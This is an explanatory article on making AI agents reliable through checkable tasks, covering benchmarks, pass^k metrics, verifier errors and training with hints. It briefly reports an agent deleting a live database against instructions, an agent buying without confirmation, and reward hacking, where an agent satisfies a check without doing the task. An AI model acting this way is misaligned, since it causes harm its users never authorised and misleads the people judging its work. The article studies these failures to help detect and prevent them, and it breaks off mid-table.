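# From checkable tasks to reliable AI performance

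## What "checkable" and "reliable" mean

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to look up records, run programs and change data, often over many steps and in conversation with a person. Developers train and test agents mostly on checkable tasks, which are tasks whose results a person or a program can easily judge. For example, code must pass a set of tests, a sum must match an answer key, or a record must end up in the right state. Reliability is a separate property, because an agent may handle a request correctly once and fail on the identical request an hour later. This can happen because a language model picks its words partly at random, and a small difference early in a task can lead to a different action later.

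*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents that developers had judged capable then failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts online for a user, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

### A refund and a booking change

An agent might serve the customers of an online shop and the guests of a hotel chain. When a customer wants a refund for part of an order, the agent has to identify the order and the item, check that the item qualifies, get any confirmation that is still missing, and change only that record. When a guest wants to move a reservation, the agent has to find it, check whether a room is free on the new dates, read the change policy, and then either change the booking or explain why it can't.

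*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) turns requests of this kind into a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a common scoring rule. The researchers, from Microsoft and four American universities, call it Thinkingbox-Bench. It has 507 tasks in five business domains: retail, travel and hospitality, car insurance, staff IT support at an online bank, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. They invented the companies, customers and records, but took the structure of the requests from a confidential collection of real support cases. In the hotel tasks, for example, the agent gets a policy of 3,684 words and 38 tools, ten of which can change data, and a task takes 8.8 actions on average.

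A second language model plays the customer. Its opening message is the same in every attempt at a task and often leaves out something the agent needs. For example, one guest asks for a quiet room on an upcoming stay but gives no booking reference. The simulated customer has the missing facts but supplies them only when the agent asks. It has no tools and cannot see the database. Li and colleagues instruct it to stay cooperative and keep to one goal, and they limit it to ten follow-up messages. Each agent attempts every task 20 times, starting each attempt with a fresh copy of the database.

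When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a correct final state written in advance. The agent may reach that state by any route, including looking things up in a different order, asking extra questions or recovering from a failed call. An attempt passes only if the agent has made every required change with the right values and no other changes. On 477 of the tasks, this comparison alone determines whether the attempt passes. On the other 30, a language model also judges the final reply, for instance on whether it disclosed confidential information about a hotel, and the attempt must pass both checks.

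One failed attempt shows how strict the comparison is. A shop customer demanded a full refund or a large discount because her $745 stand mixer was two weeks late. The agent found the order, read the policy, correctly told her that her type of account did not qualify for compensation, and opened a support ticket. The attempt failed because the agent then marked the ticket as solved, when the policy required it to stay on hold until the carrier had sorted out the delivery. The agent's last message also broke off mid-sentence, but that alone would not have made the attempt fail, because the grading of retail tasks covers only the database.

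The design follows *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for retail and airline support that also used a language model as the customer and graded the final contents of the database. In one retail task, the agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of a particular item, refunded to a particular credit card, and its replies contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

### What makes a task checkable

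A check, or verifier, is any procedure that accepts or rejects a result. Examples include the database comparison, a test suite, an answer key, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, a human reviewer, and a second language model with a marking scheme. The check should look at what happened rather than at what the agent wrote about it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) similarly recommends checking the mail server's log rather than asking the model whether it sent an email.

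Checks make mistakes in both directions. A false accept passes a wrong result. Thinkingbox-Bench has a known opening for these: an agent that refunds the right amount and then tells the customer a different amount still passes on most tasks. Li and colleagues tolerate this because a language model judging every reply would add its own inconsistencies to the scores. A false reject fails a right result. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking task in the successor to *τ-bench*, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and failed the test as written. (An airline might side with the test.)

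A task is checkable when a check exists that takes much less work than doing the task and is mostly right. The booking change qualifies because a computer can quickly compare two small databases, while making the change correctly means applying a long policy over several steps. Building the check takes more work than running it. Li and colleagues inspected every task by hand, and they left out requests that a company could defensibly resolve in several ways, because each task needs a single correct final state. The benchmark therefore covers only the support work that fits the check. Booking changes are also much harder to check in service than in training and testing. A hotel that uses the agent with real guests has no correct final database to compare against, because nobody has worked out the answer in advance.

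Training can use the same verdicts as testing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers start from an existing model, the base model, and let it attempt each task several times; Li and colleagues use eight attempts in their own training runs. The check grades each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so nobody has to supply a worked solution. The training software then compares each grade with the group's average. Suppose three of eight attempts at a booking change pass. The average is 0.375, so each passing attempt is 0.625 above it and each failing attempt is 0.375 below. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in the passing attempts a little more likely and those in the failing attempts a little less likely, and repeats this over many tasks. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every grade equals the average and the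 model learns nothing from the group. Because training relies only on the grades, it reinforces a wrongly accepted attempt as strongly as a correct one. A check that looked only at whether the ticket said "solved" could produce an agent that closes tickets without issuing refunds. Satisfying a check without doing the task it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

### Three ways to count passes

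Suppose the agent attempts one booking change 20 times and passes 14 times. Three measures give very different impressions of that record.

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that pass, here 14 in 20, or 70%. For a whole benchmark it is the average over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task passes. Pass^k (read "pass hat k" or "pass to the k") is the chance that all k of them pass. Li and colleagues compute the two for each task from n recorded attempts, of which s passed, and then average over tasks:

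- pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = (s / n)^k

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With k = 3, there are 1,140 ways to pick three of the 20 attempts, and 20 of those include only attempts from the six failures, so the chance of drawing at least one pass is 1 − 20/1,140, or 98.2%. The chance of three passes in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k: at least one passes | pass^k: all pass |
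|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.96% | 16.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 0.08% |

El Filali and Bedar use almost the same example, an agent that succeeds at 70% of flight rebookings. They get about 97% for at least one success in three attempts and 34.3% for three successes. Their first figure is slightly lower because they treat 70% as the agent's true success rate, whereas the formula above is for drawing without replacement from a record of 20 attempts. *τ-bench*, which introduced pass^k, used a different formula that counts the ways to choose k passes from the recorded ones, so it gives zero when the record has fewer than k passes. Li and colleagues chose the power formula so that hard tasks would not all get the same score.

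The measure that matters depends on what happens to failed attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who asks for five versions of a function, runs the tests and keeps one that works. For that use, a model that succeeds on 70% of attempts is close to perfect. An agent needs a high pass^k when nobody is picking out its good attempts. For example, if an agent issues refunds on a live system, a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong card.

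### From repeated success to reliability

An average over tasks can hide how failures are distributed across them. For example, two agents could each have a pass@1 of 70% on ten booking tasks, where the first always passes seven and always fails the other three, while the second passes each task 70% of the time. A hotel can use the first agent if staff handle the three kinds of request it fails, but they would have to check everything the second agent does.

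The difference is consistency, which means getting the same outcome when the same task is run again. Rabanser and colleagues score each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that pass, and average the scores over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent passes all 20 attempts or fails all 20, and 0 if it passes 10. The booking change, with 14 passes, scores 0.16. They also measure whether an agent takes similar steps each time, which matters to an auditor, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

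Robustness means keeping the success rate when the wording, the tools or the surroundings change but the task does not. For example, one customer may write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan", the booking system may return its columns in a new order, or a tool may time out and have to be called again. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate under the changed conditions by the original rate and cap the result at 1, so an agent that falls from 70% to 56% when customers rephrase their requests scores 0.8. The surroundings include the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, files and instructions. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together.

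In practice, consistency and robustness overlap somewhat. The simulated customer in Thinkingbox-Bench words its follow-up messages a little differently each time, so 20 attempts at one task test the agent's consistency and, to a small degree, its robustness.

Two further properties, predictability and safety, come from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure has serious consequences. Predictability helps staff know when to step in. If an agent states that it is 80% sure a refund is allowed, it should be right in about 80% of such cases. Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. They deliberately leave it out of their overall reliability score. An agent that did the most serious kind of damage in 2% of its tasks would still score 0.98 for safety, and averaging that figure with others would hide the problem.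 *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern, in which most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, as common among agents. It adds recoverability and governability as requirements for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

Rabanser and colleagues define all of these separately from raw ability, which lets them give a modest system credit for being dependable within its limits. That separation goes too far for a shop that needs its refunds done. An agent that refused every refund would be consistent and predictable, and would never pay out money by mistake, but it wouldn't do the job. Reliability in the fuller sense includes succeeding nearly every time across the conditions in which people will use the system, with failures that are foreseeable and limited in harm. For the booking agent, that means moving the right reservation however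 the guest phrases the request, and handing the case to a person when the policy is unclear.

Before a company lets such an agent handle refunds and bookings, it needs to know three things. The first is whether a model can learn the task from a check at all. Learning has to come first because training has nothing to reinforce when all eight attempts in a group fail. The second is whether the trained model succeeds every time, including when conditions change and when the work gets longer. Researchers often describe length by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The third is which steps in training, testing and deployment turn occasional success into reliable success.

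## Judging whether a checkable task can be learned

A company that wants a dependable booking agent first has to find out whether training on a check can teach the task. The best-known answer comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts from the fact that people can check some results, such as a solved Sudoku, much faster than they can produce them. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking can also take longer than producing the result. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

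His "verifier's law" has two parts. The ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose, since Wei gives no scale for either quantity. He does list five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
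- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

The test version of the booking change does well on the first four but lacks the fifth. An agent scores 0 whether it moves the right reservation to the wrong date or never finds the reservation at all. Wei does not think this matters much, because developers can average pass/fail results over many examples to get a graded score. Averaging works for comparing two versions of an agent, but it doesn't help when every attempt fails, because the average is then zero too.

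Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or tests. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, distinguishes two cases. A coding task may come with tests that the agent can still run when working for a customer. Without the answer key to a competition maths problem, however, checking a bare answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. Booking changes are like the maths problems, so training on them helps only if what the model learns carries over to requests for which nobody has a key.

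In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, described much the same idea in terms of how far an AI system can "practice" a task (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the environment must be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt, efficient, so that it can make many attempts, and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can grade each one. Because his list covers the attempt as well as the check, it rules out some tasks that seem to meet Wei's criteria. For example, a hotel's annual profit is easy to check in its accounts, but the hotel can't rerun the year with different prices. Booking changes can be reset in a test system, but not with real guests.

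Someone also has to train a model on the task. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports a 2026 talk in which Karpathy attributed the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to what the developer had put into the training data. Karpathy said users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". A hotel chain that can build a checkable environment for its own bookings can get around this by doing the training itself.

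### Factoring and the strong claim

Wei supports the second part of his law, which is a strong claim, with the history of benchmarks. Most were easy to verify, and AI systems have gone on to solve them. He also cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates many candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

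The benchmark history is weaker evidence for the law than it looks. Researchers have little reason to publish a benchmark if they expect that no system will ever make progress on it, so the tasks that would count against the law are mostly missing from the record.

One such task is factoring. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook imagines someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks for the primes, given only the product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difficulty. More generally, mathematicians don't know whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (the P versus NP question), so ease of checking alone can't guarantee a solution.

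Keles uses factoring to argue directly against the strong claim. In chess or programming, comparing two attempts shows which was better, and a model can learn from the difference. But a wrong pair of factors gives no information about how wrong it is. Keles therefore proposes "verifiable progress" as the real limit on what models can learn. He considers the objection that a model could learn to carry out a factoring program step by step, and replies that this is not what people mean when they say a model has got better at something. That reply is weak, since a customer who needs the factors won't care how the agent found them. A stronger reply is that every known factoring program for ordinary computers is far too slow for numbers of this size.

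Whether factoring refutes Wei's claim depends on what "possible to solve" means. If it means possible in principle, factoring qualifies, because trying every candidate would eventually find the factors, and the claim fails unless somebody discovers a much better method. If it means possible with a realistic amount of work, factoring is not a counterexample, but then nobody can tell in advance whether a new task qualifies, which is what the company wanted to know. Factoring also lacks Wei's fifth property. Models learn many other tasks that lack it, because their attempts at those tasks already pass occasionally, but a random guess at a 1,000-digit prime factor is right less than once in 10^990 tries.

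### When checking is harder than producing

Another objection is that checking is not always easier than producing. It is easy to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, since even an empty program does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. Similarly, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but the only known way to confirm that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes is to factor it.

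The usual reply is that a client doesn't have to judge every possible submission. A client who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask the programmer for a simpler one, or for a proof that it halts. Cook gives practical examples of proofs that can accompany an answer. A computer that has shown a large number to be prime can produce a certificate that another computer verifies quickly. Some optimisation methods also produce a proof that their answer is the best one, so a phone can check what a much larger machine found.

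Sending unclear work back is less useful against an adversary, who will look for a bad program that seems plainly fine. The adversary needs only one hidden flaw, so the client has to be right about every input. Defenders of checking answer that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, and that a second AI system could point it out. This would help, but confirming flaws one at a time doesn't show that none are left. Few examples of undetectable flaws are known, but that is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because people would mostly fail to notice them.

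Kim makes the related point that a model can stick to the kinds of solution it handles well, while a check must correctly judge any solution it receives. This matters in training even when nobody has bad intentions, because training also reinforces attempts that the check wrongly accepts. The database comparison works fairly well because it covers every record after one particular request. As with the halting problem, no number of passed tests can prove that the agent will never reveal a guest's address to a stranger, because that is a claim about all possible conversations.

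### The first success

Even with a perfect check, training has nothing to reinforce until the model succeeds. If a model passes a task with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains at least one pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8. The last column shows how often a trial of 64 attempts would contain no passes.

| Success rate per attempt | Group of 8 contains a pass | 64 attempts contain no pass |
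|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 52.6% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 3.8% |
| 8% | 48.7% | 0.5% |

At a 0.1% pass rate, only about one group in 125 gives the model something to learn from, which works out to about 1,000 attempts per useful group. At 8%, about half the groups are useful. Larger groups help but use more compute, and at 0.1% even a group of 64 contains a pass only 6.2% of the time.

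These rates apply to single tasks. An agent that averages 8% on 100 booking tasks may always pass eight of them and never pass the other 92. In that case, training has no mixed groups to learn from.

Models often fail every attempt at a task. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, gave a model with 4 billion parameters 32 attempts at each problem in a large maths set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, tested a smaller model on 2,000 competition problems, and it failed all 64 attempts on 147 of them. When they ran new groups of eight attempts on those 147 problems, 2.2% of the groups contained a success. If all the problems were equally hard, that is about one success in 360 attempts, so success was rare rather than impossible.

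Zhu and Han then trained the model on all 2,000 problems for 1,200 steps to see whether progress on the other problems would help it solve the 147. The share of the 147 that it solved at least once in eight attempts rose to about 24% within 400 steps and stayed there for the rest of training.

Changing the training method doesn't solve this. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a route-finding puzzle. Ten branches, each ten points long, lead out from a centre, and the model has to give the path to a named endpoint. The model never solved it, either with plain reinforcement learning or with any of three refinements. Two of the refinements grade each intermediate step by continuing from it several times and counting how often the continuations succeed. When none succeed, every step gets the same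 grade. *RewardFlow* (2026) describes the same limit for agents, in a method that passes credit back from successful end states to the steps before them.

Prakash and Buvanesh also tried grading the steps with stronger models, which solved the puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time. At least half the steps then got a non-zero grade, but the trained model still failed, and its answers often broke down into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models worked too differently from the model in training for their grades to be useful.

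Qu and colleagues tested methods that push a model to vary its attempts. Adding a reward for more varied word choices made the output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Rewarding the model for at least one success among several attempts, instead of for each success, did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Ways to create first successes

Developers can show the model how to do the task, give it easier versions, grade parts of the work, or give it hints.

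The most direct method is to train the weaker model to imitate demonstrations by a person or a stronger model before reinforcement learning starts. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) tests this on 200 maths and search tasks that a small model had failed even with several corrections from a stronger one. Imitation training on other tasks raised the small model's success rate on these 200 from zero to 17.3% in maths and 20.4% in search, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.3% and 26.3%.

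Someone has to produce the demonstrations, which usually need to cover the whole task. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) reports that on problems where every attempt fails, replacing one step with a stronger model's version is often not enough, because an attempt may contain several mistakes. Imitation may also teach less than practice. When Zhu and Han trained their small model to copy full solutions to 128 of the unsolved problems, its average over nine benchmarks rose by 3 points, compared with 10.5 points when it trained on the same problems with gradually shrinking hints. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds that training directly on stored solutions can make later learning less stable and reduce the variety of what the model tries.

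Prakash and Buvanesh got a model to solve the full-size puzzle by mixing in an equal number of easier puzzles, each with five branches of five points, without changing the training method. Puzzles that were too easy did not help. With only two branches, the model learned to try two and then answer. With branches two points long, it learned to look the answer up and never learned to backtrack. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so developers do not have to guess the right size.

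Qu and colleagues found the opposite in maths. They trained a model on 256 hard problems and 256 that it already solved about 30% of the time, and it solved fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. Training mostly improved its performance on problems that already earned reward.

The most likely explanation is that the easier puzzles were small copies of the hard one, while the easier maths problems were not scaled-down versions of the hard maths problems. Other experiments support this. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares 1,012 chains of easy, medium and hard coding problems, each built around one underlying task, with unrelated problems of matching difficulty. The chains gave better results on medium and hard problems. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) looks at which simpler problem helped most with each of 100 very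 hard maths problems. Most of these simpler problems used smaller numbers or simpler conditions, and very few taught the trick that the solution needed. But related problems don't always help. In a small experiment by Qu and colleagues, the model learned one hard problem more slowly when it also trained on a similarly worded easy one.

For the booking agent, an easier version of the task might have one guest, one reservation and a half-page policy. Training on many password resets would probably not help. Designing the easier versions takes work, and training on them takes computing time.

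Partial credit means grading how much of a solution is right. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on programming puzzles in a language they had invented so that the model could not have seen it before. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a coloured tape only if it contains a certain sequence of colours. The model, again with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions produced no improvement. Rewarding the share of tests passed led to some progress for about 100 steps, but then progress stalled with almost no complete solutions. When the researchers then switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before climbing abruptly to nearly 100%.

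The same recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the partial score rose a little but the model never produced a complete solution. Partial credit also needs a check that splits into meaningful parts, and a careless split can reward the wrong behavior. If the booking agent earned credit for the share of database records in the correct final state, doing nothing would score close to 100%, because most records should not change. A better score would count only the required changes and subtract points for any others.

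Hints give the model part of a worked solution and leave it to finish. Zhu and Han had a much larger model write out solutions to their 147 problems and showed the small model different amounts of them:

| Share of the solution shown | Groups of 8 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

On a single problem, the effect can be much more sudden. *Reuse your FLOPs* gives examples where accuracy stays near zero until the hint reaches one key step, then jumps.

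The hard part is removing the hints, which the model won't have when it is put to use. Zhu and Han limited the hint length for each problem and gave the model hints of random length up to that limit. Whenever at least half of a group of attempts succeeded with a shorter hint, that length became the new limit, and the limit never went back up. By the end, about 60% of the practice was without hints. Under a rival method that lengthened hints again after failures, the share levelled off at about 40%. Qu and colleagues used a simpler method, mixing the original problems with copies that included a short opening from a human or other reliable solution. What the model learned from the copies carried over to the originals, and the model solved 10% more of the hard problems than with standard training.

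*AutoScaffold* (2026) gives a snapshot of such a training run, in which a separate AI system adjusts the hints as training goes on. Of 2,560 maths problems, 575 had only failures and 156 only successes, so the model was learning nothing from 28.6% of them. Lengthening the hints from 25% of a solution to 45% or 50% had earlier led to at least one success on about 55–60% of the failing problems. The system also tracks how well the model does without hints on 200 separate problems, to catch growing dependence on them.

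Hints require existing solutions. Zhu and Han had to drop 11 of the 147 problems because their larger model failed on them. First successes also don't make a model reliable. On 22 similar problems kept out of training, the small model passed 31.8% of attempts after training with hints, up from 0.6%. These experiments used small models, mostly on maths and puzzles, and Zhu and Han did not test agents that use tools. A larger model would face the same barrier on harder tasks.

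### A procedure for a new task

The experiments suggest a procedure, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Rule out false failures.** Run a known correct solution through the check and make sure that it passes. Then make sure that attempts have room to finish. Qu and colleagues warn that a tight limit on length can make easy problems look hard.

2. **Make eight attempts at each task.** For 100 booking changes, this takes 800 attempts. Look at each task separately. Tasks with some passes and some failures are ready for training, and tasks with eight passes are more useful for testing.

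3. **Make 56 more attempts at each task that had no success.** If there are 30 such tasks, this adds 1,680 attempts. The total of 64 per task matches Zhu and Han's test, and the count gives a rough guide to what to do next:

| Successes in 64 | What the count suggests | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The success rate is probably below about 4.6% | Create first successes before training |
| 1 to 4 | Roughly 12–40% of groups of eight would contain a pass | Train with larger groups, or start with partial credit |
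| 5 or more | About half the groups, or more, would contain a pass | Train directly |

The 4.6% figure is a 95% upper limit, because a task with a higher success rate would produce 64 straight failures less than 5% of the time. Partial credit can be worth using even when the model has a few successes. Sun and colleagues found that a short period of it made later training faster and steadier.

4. **Read some of the failures, then add help in stages.** A booking agent that always fails at the same tool call may just need a better description of the tool. Otherwise, show it a quarter of a solution, then half, then all of it. If it still fails with the whole solution in front of it, more hints won't help, and the cause may be the tools, the instructions or a model that is too weak.

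5. **Decide in advance when to stop.** A flat curve alone is a poor reason to give up. Sun and colleagues ran 768 attempts per step, so their 450 steps below 1% came to about 346,000 attempts before the sudden improvement. What set that family of puzzles apart from the one that never improved was an occasional complete success. It therefore makes sense to stop once the partial score has levelled off and there are still no complete solutions, and to continue up to a fixed budget if there are a few. Two families of puzzles are thin evidence for this rule. With hints, the number to watch is success without them on tasks outside the training set. If that stays flat while success with hints rises, the model is learning to use the hints, and the company should try a stronger model or leave those requests to its staff.

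## Testing the check before training on it

Running a known correct solution through the check shows that the check can accept a right result, but not how often it rejects other right results or accepts wrong ones. A company can estimate both rates before training, using attempts its agent has already made and some results its staff create.

### Measuring false accepts and false rejects

The most direct method is to have people grade a sample of attempts without seeing the check's verdicts. The sample has to include both accepted attempts, to find false accepts, and rejected ones, to find false rejects. Suppose the booking agent makes 1,000 attempts and the check accepts 220. Staff grade half of the accepted attempts, 110, and find 90 of them right. They also grade a tenth of the 780 rejected attempts, 78, and find two right. Scaling up gives about 180 right attempts that the check accepted,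 20 right ones that it rejected and 40 wrong ones that it accepted. The check therefore accepts 90% of right attempts (180 of 200) and 5% of wrong ones (40 of 800).

The 90% is a rough estimate because it depends on just two rejected attempts. It would be 95% if staff had found one right attempt among the 78, and 82% if they had found four.

Testing for particular mistakes takes less work with made-up results. Staff can copy the correct final database and put one error into each copy, such as a wrong date, a change to another guest's reservation, or an extra change alongside the correct one. The check should reject every copy. If it rejects 60 out of 60, its false-accept rate on mistakes like these is probably below 5%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% takes about 300 copies, if it rejects them all. Neither estimate covers mistakes that nobody thought of, and a model may produce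 some of those during training.

Correct results in an unusual form test for the opposite error, rejecting a right answer. An exact comparison might reject a booking note that records the guest's request in different words. Maths checks can likewise reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an audit of four configurations of widely used maths checks. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

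It also helps to run an agent that does nothing. If it passes a task, either the check is faulty or the correct outcome is to leave the records alone, as when a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids. In the second case, the database comparison grades the records correctly, but it gives the same grade to a polite refusal and no reply at all, so these tasks also need a check on the reply.

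Software failures should be counted separately from the agent's own. Li and colleagues treat an attempt that ends in a system error as a failure, which makes sense for a benchmark. In training, the same rule would discourage whatever the agent was doing when a server went down.

### What an accepted result is worth

The two error rates don't say how far to trust a pass, because that also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let p be the agent's success rate, a the chance that the check accepts a right result, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Right results that pass make up p·a of all attempts, and wrong results that pass make up (1 − p)·b. So:

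share of accepted results that are right = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, as in the example above, 1,000 attempts give these results:

| Success rate (p) | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 630 | 15 | 98% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The same check is much less useful on harder tasks, but its overall accuracy doesn't show this. When the agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, the check gives the right verdict 94% of the time. When the agent succeeds on only 2%, the check is right about 95% of the time, but nearly three quarters of the attempts it passes are failures.

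The check's errors also distort the measured success rate. At a true rate of 2%, the check accepts 6.7% of attempts, more than three times the true rate. A company that knows both error rates can correct for this by calculating (accepted share − b) / (a − b), which gives 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. But when successes are rare, a small error in b can change the result a lot. If b is actually 6% rather than 5%, the same 6.7% implies a true rate of about 0.8%.

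On hard tasks, reducing false accepts first is usually better. At a 2% success rate, accepting every correct result would raise the share of accepted results that are correct from 27% to only 29%. Cutting the false accept rate b from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 79%.

The kind of check gives some idea of which error to expect. Gupta and Joshi find that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. They report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, a rule-based check rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By the formula, if the model being graded succeeded 20% of the time, 38% of the answers this judge accepts would be right. At a success rate of 2%, about 5% would be right.

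The table may make the check look better on hard tasks than it is, because it keeps a and b fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a judge without an answer key rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers the judge caught also fell, from 68% to 17%, as the models writing the answers got stronger. A company should therefore measure its check on the tasks and model it plans to use in training, and measure again when either changes.

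### Audits of coding benchmarks

A coding benchmark can contain many errors even after careful review. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests grade the change. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one test fails any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. In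 another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One problem's description mentions a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. That share comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If correct solutions to all 82 failed, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for real improvement.

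Over-strict tests, which reject correct solutions, also favour models that have seen the original fix, so scores can reflect memory rather than programming skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In at least one, the model's reasoning drew on later release notes for the software.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Both reviews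 covered only flagged tasks, so they could not find faults in the other 445.

The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. False accepts are also easy to overlook in ordinary use because they look like any other success, while a false reject leaves a failure that somebody may look into.

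METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for false accepts by having four maintainers from three software projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, but approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and the models' scores fell by about 24 percentage points on average.

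Not all of these were strictly false accepts. Some changes failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Passing the badly written ones was wrong only if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a project would accept the code, rather than whether it works. METR also points out that the models could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

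METR's maintainers reviewed failed changes to 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of them. This result is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4% because the two reviews measured different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject some correct solution to a hard problem, while the maintainers judged particular failed changes, most of which were wrong.

### How much a weaker check would miss

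For refunds and bookings, Li and colleagues measured what would happen if a company replaced the database comparison with something simpler. They took 121,680 recorded attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed, and applied three weaker checks to the failures:

| What the weaker check requires | Failed attempts it would pass |
|---|---|
| The agent declares that it has finished and its last message asks no question | 84.9% |
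| The same, and the agent used a tool that changes data | 80.9% |
| The same, and the last tool call returned no explicit error | 67.2% |

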